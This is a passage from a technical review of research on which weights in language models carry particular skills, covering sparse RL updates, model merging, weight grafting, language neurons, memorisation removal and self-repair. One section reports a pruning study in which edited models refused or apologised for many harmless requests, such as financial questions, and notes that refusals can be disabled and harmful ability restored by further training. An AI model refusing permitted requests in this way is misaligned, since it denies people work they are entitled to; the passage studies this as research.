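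Some of their comparisons support this. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case and 69% in another, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. An explicit penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference. 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Yu and colleagues tested another possible cause of sparse updates, that RL provides only one reward per answer. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on every token of a student's own answers. In seven models trained this way, 64% to 83% of the weights still looked unchanged, so sparse updates do not require sparse rewards. In two models trained by SFT on a teacher's fixed answers, only 27% and 29% of the weights looked unchanged.

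However, the SFT runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate in the corresponding distillation runs, and went through the data three times instead of once. At the higher rate, a weight near 0.02 can change its stored value after about 6 steps in the same direction instead of 61. The learning rate could therefore account for much of the difference. JustRL, an RL model in the same study, had only 35% of its weights unchanged, close to the share in the SFT models.

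Miahi and Belilovsky point out that RL typically needs smaller learning rates than SFT to remain stable. In their experiments, training broke down at learning rates above about 0.000005. The contrast between RL and SFT therefore describes common practice accurately, but nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the training text from that of the learning rate. Doing so would take SFT and RL runs with the same learning rate and number of steps.

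### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern of RL updates with what they call three gates. The first keeps each step small. RL shifts the probabilities of the model's existing answers only slightly each time. For a small step δ, the size of this shift is approximately

½ δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights and plays much the same role here as the Hessian. The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. Moving along a steep direction uses up the permitted shift quickly, so updates should mostly follow flat directions and leave the strongest directions in each weight matrix nearly intact. The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

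The evidence for the third gate is strong, but the second is harder to test because measuring curvature directly takes too much computation for long chains of reasoning. As a substitute for curvature, Zhu and colleagues use "principal weights", the positions with the largest entries when each matrix is rebuilt from its strongest directions alone. RL's visible changes fell on these positions less often than chance would predict. Yu and colleagues found the same for distillation, with about 5% of visible changes landing on the top tenth of principal weights.

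But principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides changes to large weights. In Yu and colleagues' distilled models, the smallest tenth of the weights received 21% to 37% of the visible changes. RL may therefore only appear to avoid the principal weights. Zhu and colleagues found even less overlap when they excluded principal weights that were also small. However, excluding them makes the problem worse, because it leaves only the large principal weights, whose changes are hardest to see.

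In one experiment, researchers rotated some of the attention matrices in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without changing the model's outputs, then repeated the training. The overlap between the positions that changed in this run and those that changed in the original run fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high elsewhere. Which positions change therefore depends on how the pretrained model's weights are arranged. However, a rotation also alters which entries are small, so the result fits an explanation based on rounding just as well as one based on curvature.

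TinyLoRA poses another difficulty for the second gate. It confines RL to each matrix's strongest directions and can still improve a model, so RL does not have to avoid those directions to work, even if full RL training tends to.

### How much does weight size explain?

If small weights show changes more readily in every run, the sets of changed weights will overlap across runs even if training does not target particular weights. The right baseline would be random sets of weights with the same mix of magnitudes, but these papers compare their overlaps only with random sets chosen without regard to magnitude.

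Yu and colleagues compared RL and distillation runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Distillation visibly changed 17% of all the weights, and 37% of the changed weights were among the smallest tenth. Distillation therefore changed roughly 62% of the smallest tenth and 12% of the rest. The same calculation for RL gives roughly 66% and 17%.

Suppose each run had picked its weights at random within these two size groups. The share of all weights that changed in both runs would then be

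0.1 × 0.62 × 0.66 + 0.9 × 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 5.9%

Without accounting for size, we would expect an overlap of 3.7% by chance, but the actual overlap was 11.5%. This crude split by size explains a little over a quarter of the overlap beyond chance. Size probably explains more than that, because weights within each group also differ a lot in size, but the available figures don't show how much more.

Training experiments give more direct evidence that some weights are better to train than others. Zhu and colleagues trained different parts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL and averaged its accuracy over four maths benchmarks:

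| Weights trained | Share of weights | Accuracy after 320 steps | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Yu and colleagues obtained a similar result with distillation. On two years of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the best average accuracy was 35.5% when they trained all the weights, 35.1% when they trained only the weights that the full run had changed, and 32.9% when they trained a random set of the same size. The model started at about 27%, so training the random set gave roughly 70% of the full gain.

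The preference therefore seems real but modest. Rounding may contribute even here, because the network computes with the bf16 weights. If a mask selects mostly large weights, many of the steps may never accumulate enough to affect the model's answers. Repeating the comparison entirely in fp32 would remove this effect.

### The same weights, moved in different directions

Two runs that change the same weights do not necessarily make the same change, since one might raise a weight that the other lowers. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the changes from separate RL runs were nearly orthogonal in every layer, meaning they had almost no direction in common.

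For one pair of 7-billion-parameter maths models, 11.5% of the weights had changed in both, compared with about 3.3% expected by chance given how many weights changed in each model. Almost half of these shared weights (5.6 of the 11.5 percentage points) had moved in opposite directions, about as many as if the directions were random. This is what should happen if changes to small weights become visible in every run while different pressures determine their direction. The directions agreed much more in DeepScaleR and a related coding model, where only about a tenth of the shared weights had moved in opposite directions.

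Wu and colleagues studied model merging, which combines separately trained models without further training, for example by averaging their weights. When they averaged pairs of 7-billion-parameter RL models, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 12 to 18 percentage points below the average of the two parents. A pair of SFT models scored 13 points above its parents' average. The RL result is unexpected because sparse changes should overlap less often, which might make them easier to combine.

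That contrast exaggerates the difference. One of the SFT parents had dropped from the original model's 71.5% on MATH to 45.5%, and the merged model scored 71.9%, so merging mainly restored the lost accuracy. On the easier GSM8K problems, the merged SFT model did beat both parents, scoring 94.2% against their 86.8% and 86.2%. In a pair of smaller SFT models, however, averaging reduced accuracy on MATH by 3.7 points.

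The merged RL models are more puzzling. They scored 61% to 63% on MATH, well below the original model, even though both parents had improved on it and averaging keeps half of each parent's change. Conflicting changes and a disruption to the format of the answers may both be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues' own method, which gives priority to the more sensitive model where two changes conflict, raised accuracy to about 69–71%, still below the parents' average.

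### Which part of the change carries the skill

Even if nearly every weight moves, most of the movement might be irrelevant to the new skill. Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* with a method called grafting. It copies selected weights from the fine-tuned model into the original one:

θ_graft = *m* ⊙ θ_tuned + (1 − *m*) ⊙ θ_original

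The mask *m* has a one for each copied weight. Panigrahi and colleagues searched for a mask that worked well on the task and found that grafting about 0.01% of the parameters was sufficient to get most of the gain from fine-tuning. In a model with 125 million parameters, that is about 12,500.

In the same year, Le Yu and colleagues introduced DARE, which undoes each weight's change with probability *p* and divides the remaining changes by 1 − *p*. When *p* is 90%, the remaining changes become ten times as large. Models often kept their new abilities after DARE removed 90% or more of the changes.

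A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose fine-tuning raises 10,000 weights by 0.0001 each, and all of them multiply an input of 1 and feed the same output. The output rises by 1. If DARE keeps a random share *k* of the changes and divides them by *k*, the output still rises by 1 on average, with a typical error of

0.0001 × √(10,000 × (1 − *k*) / *k*)

This error is 3% of the total change in the output when DARE keeps 10% of the weight changes, 10% when it keeps 1%, and 100% when it keeps 0.01%. The method relies on many small weight changes that push the output in the same direction. If the original weight changes had largely cancelled out and raised the output by only 0.05, an error of 0.03 would be 60% of the total change.

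DARE weakens the idea that a graft shows where a skill is located. If almost any random tenth of the changes is enough after rescaling, a very large number of subsets are sufficient, including ten that do not overlap. A subset is therefore not special just because it works. Searching for a mask is also a form of training, as lottery-ticket research on supermasks showed.

The two results are compatible. In the example above, a random 0.01% of the changes would be useless, so a graft that small must depend on careful selection. The DARE result also does not rule out that the skill sits in those 12,500 weights. DARE would keep about 1,250 of their changes and make them ten times as large, which could preserve their combined effect. The result does suggest that no single one of those weights is indispensable. A better way to test whether the skill depends on the grafted changes would be to undo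 only those changes and check whether the fine-tuned model still has the skill.

Wu and colleagues tested random dropping more recently by merging pairs of 7-billion-parameter RL models. When DARE discarded 90% of each model's changes before averaging, the merged models scored 61% to 63% on MATH, about the same as with plain averaging. RL had visibly changed only 14% and 23% of the weights in two of the original models, so DARE kept changes to only about 1.4% and 2.3% of all their weights. But the merged models performed poorly with or without dropping, so the result does not show that an RL-trained skill would survive such heavy dropping in a single model.

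Yu and colleagues looked for the useful part of the weight change from fine-tuning among directions instead of individual weights. For each matrix in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, they kept only the strongest 1% of directions in the change, scaled the result up to the overall size of the full change, and added it to the starting weights.

| Training method | Test | Before training | Full change | Strongest 1% of directions |
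|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| On-policy distillation | AIME 2025 | 24.4% | 27.1% | 27.5% |
| SFT | AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 38.3% | 1.7% |
| SFT | AIME 2025 | 24.4% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

For distillation, 1% of the directions in the weight change reproduced the whole gain, even though the change had full rank. The collapse after SFT is harder to interpret because the SFT change was already about 17 times as large and was less concentrated in its strongest directions. Scaling those directions up may therefore have pushed the weights much too far. A fairer test would also try the SFT directions at their original strength.

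The distillation result suggests how a change can be concentrated in a few directions and still survive random dropping. Each direction spreads over nearly the whole matrix, so the changes that DARE keeps and rescales still contain an approximate copy of each strong direction, while the errors scatter across thousands of other directions. The skill can therefore depend on a few directions without depending on any small set of individual weights.

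## Locating the weights behind a particular capability

Grafting finds the weights that carry a newly learned skill by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. For an ability learned during pretraining, such as arithmetic or Vietnamese, there is usually no version of the model that lacks only that ability, so researchers instead look for weights that matter more on one kind of text than on others.

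### Score twice, subtract and remove

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Score every weight on examples of the target task.
2. Score every weight on other text.
3. Keep the weights that score high on the target task but not on the other text.
4. Remove them, then compare the harm to the target task with the harm to other tasks.

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, applied this recipe to school maths in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, MathNeuro, uses Wanda's score, which multiplies the size of a weight by the norm of its input. They calculated the scores on 500 GSM8K problems and on 500 questions from either RACE, a reading comprehension test, or MMLU, a general knowledge test. In each layer, they listed the top K% of weights for each kind of text, then removed from the maths list every weight that was also on the other list.

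A weight's own size is the same in both scores, so only the activity of its input can separate the two tasks. Suppose a weight needs a score of at least 10 to make either list:

| Input's activity on maths | Input's activity on other text | Weights that MathNeuro selects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | None |
| 5 | 4 | Sizes from 2 up to 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Sizes from 2 up to 20 |

In the second row, a weight of size 3 scores 15 on maths but also 12 on other text, so MathNeuro leaves it out. The method thus finds inputs that are more active on maths than on other text, but for many of them it skips the largest weights, so it does not select all the weights needed for maths.

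For Llama 3.2 1B, K = 15% worked best. The final selection was 1.51% of the model's parameters with MMLU as the comparison and 1.84% with RACE, or roughly 20 million weights. More than four-fifths of the top maths weights were therefore also top weights for the comparison text. Setting the selected weights to zero removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems. Its scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as when Christ and colleagues removed the same number of random weights. Without the subtraction, removing the top maths weights destroyed performance on all three tests.

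The selection was stable, since lists from two separate samples of at least 100 problems shared about 95% of their weights. The selected weights were spread almost evenly across the layers.

However, GSM8K differs from the comparison tests in format as well as subject. It requires the model to write out a solution, whereas RACE and MMLU only require it to choose an answer, and pruned models tend to lose the ability to write solutions well before the ability to choose answers. After the edit, Llama 3.2 1B's written solutions became incoherent. Sound reasoning with wrong sums would have been better evidence that the weights do arithmetic. Accuracy also fell on a multiple-choice maths test, which suggests that format is not the whole explanation, but the experiment lacks an obvious control, a task that needs long written reasoning and no numbers.

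Christ and colleagues also tried multiplying the selected weights by a constant between 1.01 and 1.1, which raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. This is weaker evidence because they tested on 200 problems, so the gain is 6 to 12 more correct answers, and because they reported the multiplier and value of K that worked best. Scaling random weights also helped some models.

### One language or all of them

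Languages make a better test case in one respect, because researchers can keep the format fixed by asking a model the same questions in several languages.

Some searches found weights that a model needs for every language. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on six languages and picked out the weights that changed least. Perturbing 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights, chosen this way, raised its perplexity on German from 18 to about 73,000, while perturbing two comparison sets raised it only to 24 and 31. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) selected weights through further pretraining on six languages. Removing the selected weights, 3% of the model, raised perplexity above 40,000 in all 11 languages in the paper's main test.

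These weights are necessary, but they are not specific to any one language and may have little to do with language itself. Three per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, and removing any set that included a super weight would cause a similar collapse. Removing the rest of the region while keeping the super weight would show whether there is a broader core.

Other researchers looked for neurons that serve only one language. LAPE, a common method that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, records how often each neuron is active in each language. A neuron that is active on 80% of Vietnamese tokens and 5% of tokens in other languages would count as a Vietnamese neuron. According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), Tang and colleagues found that switching off a language's neurons made the model worse in that language.

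A neuron can be active on Vietnamese text without being needed to process it. *CRANE* (2026) disabled neurons in Llama-2-7B and tested the model on reading comprehension in several languages. Disabling neurons chosen by LAPE, an activation-based method, caused small losses of similar size in every language. Disabling the same number of neurons chosen for their causal effect reduced accuracy in Vietnamese from 37.2% to 22.3%, with smaller losses in other languages. Each question has four options, so accuracy in Vietnamese fell from modestly above chance (25%) to slightly below it.

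Both sets of findings might be right if many of the LAPE neurons help a model write in a language but not understand it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* offers some support for this, since it found that language-selective neurons in instruction-tuned models are mainly in the final layers, close to the output.

Zeroing may also be the wrong intervention. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), setting the neurons for widely used languages to zero did not produce the intended effect in Llama-3.1-8B, so the researchers set them to −1 instead. Mistral-Nemo required −2.5. A value that low can add a strong signal as well as remove the neuron's contribution, so the resulting damage doesn't show that the model needed the neuron.

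### Memorised text and flat directions

Searching for individual weights may miss abilities that depend on directions spread across a whole matrix. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) therefore split weight matrices into directions and sorted them by loss curvature.

They used K-FAC, an approximation that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015. For one token, let *a* be the list of a matrix's inputs and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight from input *i* to output *j* is then aᵢgⱼ. Now take a change to the matrix that reads one input direction *v* and writes one output direction *u*, so that each weight changes in proportion to vᵢuⱼ. The Fisher matrix, which stands in for the Hessian, gives its curvature as

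E[(a·v)²(g·u)²] ≈ E[(a·v)²] × E[(g·u)²]

where E is an average over tokens. The approximation treats the inputs and the gradients as independent. This saves an enormous amount of memory. For one of Llama 3 8B's feed-forward matrices, the full Fisher matrix would have 3.4 million billion entries, while the two smaller matrices E[aaᵀ] and E[ggᵀ] have 222 million between them.

The eigenvectors of these two matrices are the input and output directions. Each pair of directions forms one component of the weight matrix, and the product of the two eigenvalues estimates its curvature. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 1 on the input side and 6 and 1 on the output side, the four components have curvatures of 60, 10, 6 and 1. Merullo and colleagues keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. At a share of 60%, they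 would keep only the first component.

Removing the weight directions with the lowest average curvature removes memorised text, even though earlier research linked memorised examples to high curvature, because a slight change to the weights can spoil an exact recitation. Each passage is sensitive in its own direction, so its curvature becomes small when averaged over many passages. Suppose 1,000 memorised passages each have a curvature of 100 along a private direction and zero along everyone else's. Each private direction then has an average curvature of 0.1, while a direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 5 each time, still averages 5. Sorting by average curvature therefore puts shared mechanisms at the top and private ones near the bottom.

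Merullo and colleagues measured curvature in OLMo-2 7B on about 20 million tokens. They then edited the gate- and up-projections in three of its 32 layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The table compares their edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns a mask to suppress a supplied set of memorised passages.

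| OLMo-2 7B | Unedited | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia with a source text in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
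| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |

Neither method used the quotations for training or tuning, so the second row shows that the K-FAC edit suppresses memorised text that nobody had identified for it. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed text like the passages it had trained on.

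Merullo and colleagues grouped the tasks by type and found that the edited model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions with a source text, 74–86% on recalling facts from memory and 66–74% on maths. It kept only 40% on multi-step arithmetic, which they list separately.

This is better evidence about arithmetic than MathNeuro provides. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more but did much less harm to arithmetic, so the size of the damage alone does not explain the loss. The two trivia rows are similar evidence about facts, because the model had far less trouble when the prompt contained the answer.

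The edit therefore affects more than memorised text, and it's unclear why arithmetic suffers. Merullo and colleagues leave two possibilities open. The model may have memorised many small sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that little other text uses, which would look equally flat on average. Accuracy at counting objects also fell, from 62.4% to 39.6%, but BalancedSubnet caused most of that loss too.

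The edited model was better at retaining facts that come up often. Its accuracy changed by a few points at most on relations such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the chief executives of companies. It could still continue the opening words of the US Constitution, but could no longer produce the line that follows "Double, double toil and trouble" in *Macbeth*. A direction used by thousands of documents should have higher average curvature, which fits most of this pattern.

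Merullo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on an image classifier, where they could control what the model memorised. They trained it with random labels on 10% of the images, which it could learn only by memorising them. After the K-FAC edit, the model gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

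In the language model, the edit probably hides some passages instead of erasing them. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompt, the average exact recitation doubled in length from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect further training to bring some memorised text back.

### A small set of weights behind harmful answers

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get around the refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's ability to write harmful answers depends on particular weights. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

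Orgad and colleagues followed the same method as MathNeuro but used the first-order score gw, a weight times its gradient. They averaged this signed score over 412 harmful requests and answers. A negative value means that removing the weight would make the harmful answer less likely. The sign matters because weights with a positive score suppress harmful answers. For ordinary instructions, they used the absolute value to protect any weight with a large effect in either direction. They then removed the weights that ranked high for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones.

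The resulting set contained only 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, or 0.0005–0.001% of the parameters. MathNeuro removed hundreds of times as many from a model one-eighth the size.

An automatic grader scored answers from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (fully harmful). With the models' refusals disabled, among settings that lowered performance on trivia questions by at most 5 percentage points, the best cut this score by 82–95%. Orgad and colleagues measured these reductions on the same requests they used to choose the settings. On a separate collection of requests, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after the edit. These weights are clearly important to harmful generation, but removing them leaves much of the ability intact.

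General abilities declined a little, and the models became much more wary of harmless requests:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average accuracy on reasoning and language tests | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Harmless financial questions refused | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
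| Financial answers with an apology | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.0% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models can still recognise and explain harm after losing much of their ability to produce it. This is broadly right, though Llama raises many more false alarms than before. The underlying knowledge also remains, since further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability to produce harm.

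The set is small but spread across layers. Removing only the part of it within a quarter of the layers never reproduced the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half of the layers was not enough. The weights are also not sufficient on their own, since a model that keeps them and has everything else set to zero cannot write at all.

Pruning weights identified from requests about one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about other types, such as hate speech. Orgad and colleagues think that safety training creates this shared, separable set of weights. For the same loss of trivia accuracy, pruning reduced the harm score by 92% in the safety-trained Llama model but by only 48% in its pretrained version. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, with refusals disabled and a larger permitted loss of 10 points, pruning reduced the score by 39% after supervised fine-tuning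 and 94% after preference training. But each stage also changed other things about the model, and Orgad and colleagues say that establishing the cause would require a controlled training experiment. They also cite earlier work by Wei and colleagues (2024) showing that safety training itself can depend on a small share of a model's weights.

Orgad and colleagues' method did not separate factual knowledge in the same way. When they applied it to trivia answers, harmful generation declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. The method's success with harmful answers is more informative because it does not find a separable set of weights for every ability.

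### What random and matched controls rule out

Disabling the neurons behind a capability should have a larger effect than disabling random ones, but this is only a minimum requirement. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. This shows that the neurons matter, but not that they matter for grammar in particular, because any serious disruption would change many predictions. For example, a model that predicted "the" after everything would score highly on this measure.

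As a stricter control, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights from the same matrices, in the same numbers and with nearly the same distribution of sizes. This changed neither the harm scores nor general performance, so the size of the weights does not explain the effect. However, the control did not match how active the weights' inputs were, and a large weight has little effect when its input activity is low.

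The second control removed the weights that ranked just below the chosen set. Removing them also reduced harmful answers, but by less. In Llama the difference was modest, which suggests that importance declines gradually, with no sharp boundary around a harmful-answer module.

The best-matched control comes from research on languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted each chosen neuron from its average activation on the target language to its average on the others, rather than setting it to zero. As a control, it shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In SmolLM3-3B, shifting the chosen neurons scored 1.395 on the paper's measure of damage to the target language, while shifting the random ones scored 0.010. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting random neurons had about 1% of the effect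 of shifting the chosen ones, and it harmed all languages equally. Shifting the chosen neurons harmed other languages even less than shifting the random ones did.

Some neurons therefore do serve particular languages, although choosing them by activity alone is unreliable. The evidence for a set of weights behind harmful generation is also strong, but the side effects show that this set is less specific. MathNeuro's weights pass a test against random sets of equal size, but this does not show whether they serve maths or long written answers. For memorised text, the comparison with BalancedSubnet is useful, but removing equally many K-FAC components at random from the same matrices would test more directly whether the flat ones are special.

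### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the plausible assumption that editing a fact works best in the weights that store it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already reproduced correctly.

Causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues, locates information about a fact in a model's activations. The experimenter first adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In one example, the probability the model assigned to "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle fell from 92.3% to 0.1%. The experimenter then copies the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more the probability of the right answer recovers, the more information about the fact those activations contain.

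Hase and colleagues then tested whether edits worked better in the layers where tracing had located the fact. They replaced each fact with a false one by editing the down-projection of a single layer, using ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues had designed partly on the basis of tracing results. In layer 6, ROME's usual target, edit success had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing result (−0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

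The choice of layer usually matters less than the first number suggests. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the failures there must account for most of the variation. Near-perfect success also leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

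An edit in one layer may override information that the model gathers in others. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Similarly, with very small adapters, training a few arbitrary directions improved a skill without revealing where the skill was. Causal tracing tests whether restoring certain activations is enough to recover an answer, whereas editing tests whether a layer is trainable. A layer can be trainable without having played any part in the original answer.

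Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing answers a different question, not that it is wrong. Their evidence covers short English statements of fact in models of up to 6 billion parameters, so it may not extend to broader skills or larger models. Still, it undermines the common practice of validating a location by editing there and reporting that the behaviour changed, since the same edit might have worked almost anywhere.

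Checking a localisation method directly requires an ability whose location is already known. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises two tests of localisation methods that Chang and colleagues (2024) ran on memorised text. In the first, they planted text at a known location in the model and checked whether each method found it. In the second, they used text that the model had memorised naturally. Its location was unknown, so they removed the neurons each method picked and measured what the model forgot. The methods could find neurons that contributed to a passage, but removing them often affected other memorised passages.

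Success on planted text thus does not guarantee that natural memories are equally separate, because researchers who choose where to put a passage may create a tidier arrangement than ordinary training does. The K-FAC results are consistent with this, since removing flat directions affected thousands of memories together, along with factual recall and arithmetic.

### When other parts make up for the loss

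Ablation can also miss weights that matter. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer changed its output to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards having a backup.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes the later parts of the model overcorrected, so that it favoured the answer more than before the removal.

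Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step and requires no backup. Suppose the last vector in the residual stream has 6 units in the direction of the right answer and 8 units in other directions, so its length is 10. Normalisation divides by the length, which makes the answer's share 0.6. If a head supplied 3 of the 6 units, removing it would cut the share to 0.3 if the length stayed at 10. But the length falls to about 8.5, so the share is about 0.35, and rescaling has undone about a sixth of the expected loss.

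Rushing and Nanda attribute another part to small groups of neurons, in a process they call anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues had observed that late feed-forward layers tend to suppress the most likely token. If removing a head makes that token less likely, these layers may suppress it less, which offsets some of the damage.

A small effect from removing a component is poor evidence that the component is irrelevant, because others may compensate for its loss. The critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B are an extreme example, since each looked unimportant alone. Removing a component together with its suspected backups can reveal its role, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

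Self-repair especially complicates claims of specificity, because those claims depend on finding little harm to other abilities. If MathNeuro's weights also help with reading comprehension, later layers might compensate for their loss well enough on four-choice questions to hide their role. The weights would then look specific to maths only because the model cannot do so when solving a problem in several steps.

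## Splitting weight matrices into components

Removing weights can give misleading results not only because of self-repair, but also because single weights may be the wrong units to remove. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated features. Removing any weight attached to a polysemantic neuron disturbs several computations at once.

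Even without superposition, a simple operation can involve every entry of a matrix. The matrix

A = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

averages its two inputs and writes the result to both outputs. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). In these axes the same operation is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which keeps the first coordinate and discards the second. In the original axes, no entry is zero.

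Suppose the network also needs to triple the difference between its inputs, which takes the matrix B = [[1.5, −1.5], [−1.5, 1.5]]. Training produces only the sum:

W = A + B = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

A produces the whole output on the input (1, 1), and B produces the whole output on (1, −1). Computing each output takes only one of the two parts but all four weights, so zeroing the top-left weight makes both outputs wrong.

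Parameter decomposition aims to recover parts like A and B from a trained network. It writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few for any one input. The K-FAC edit also split matrices into directions, but it ranked them by their average curvature over all text, whereas parameter decomposition determines each component's importance separately for each input.

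### Five features in two dimensions

Standard matrix methods can separate A from B because the two parts read perpendicular directions. They fail when a matrix has more parts than dimensions, as in a toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. One version squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then tries to recover all five:

output = max(0, xWWᵀ + b)

W has one row of two numbers for each feature. Training can space these rows evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. Suppose each row has length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Before the bias, the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes the two false signals of 0.31 and reduces the true one to 0.69. Slightly longer rows would restore it to 1. This works as long as few features are active at once.

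An input with one active feature uses only that feature's row, so W has five natural parts, each with one row of W and zeros elsewhere. But singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into perpendicular directions, can return at most two parts here, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*.

### Three demands and their losses

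Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, in which each component P_c is a set of values for all the network's weights. Training adjusts the components to meet three criteria.

The components P_c have to add up to the original weights θ*, a requirement called faithfulness. The loss for it is the mean squared difference between θ* and ΣP_c.

Few components should be active on any one input, a requirement called minimality. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and penalises any difference from the original output. The experimenter sets *k*, the average number of components kept per input, in advance.

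Finally, each component should be simple, meaning it involves few directions. To encourage this, the loss includes a penalty equal to the sum of λᵖ over the directions in the active components, where λ is a direction's strength and *p* is between 0 and 1. If *p* is ½, one direction of strength 4 adds 2 to the penalty, while two directions of strength 2 together add 2.83. Without the last two requirements, a single component equal to the whole network would be a perfect solution.

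On the pentagon model, the method found five components that pointed almost exactly along the five rows of W, though they were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each of the form x + max(0, x) for a different input. The method found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. Removing half the components changed the output for an input little if that input's component remained, but a great deal if it was removed. Some components also partly computed a second function.

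The method was impractical for larger networks. It recovered the right parts only for a narrow range of settings, and each component took as much memory as the original network. Splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers.

### Random masks instead of gradients

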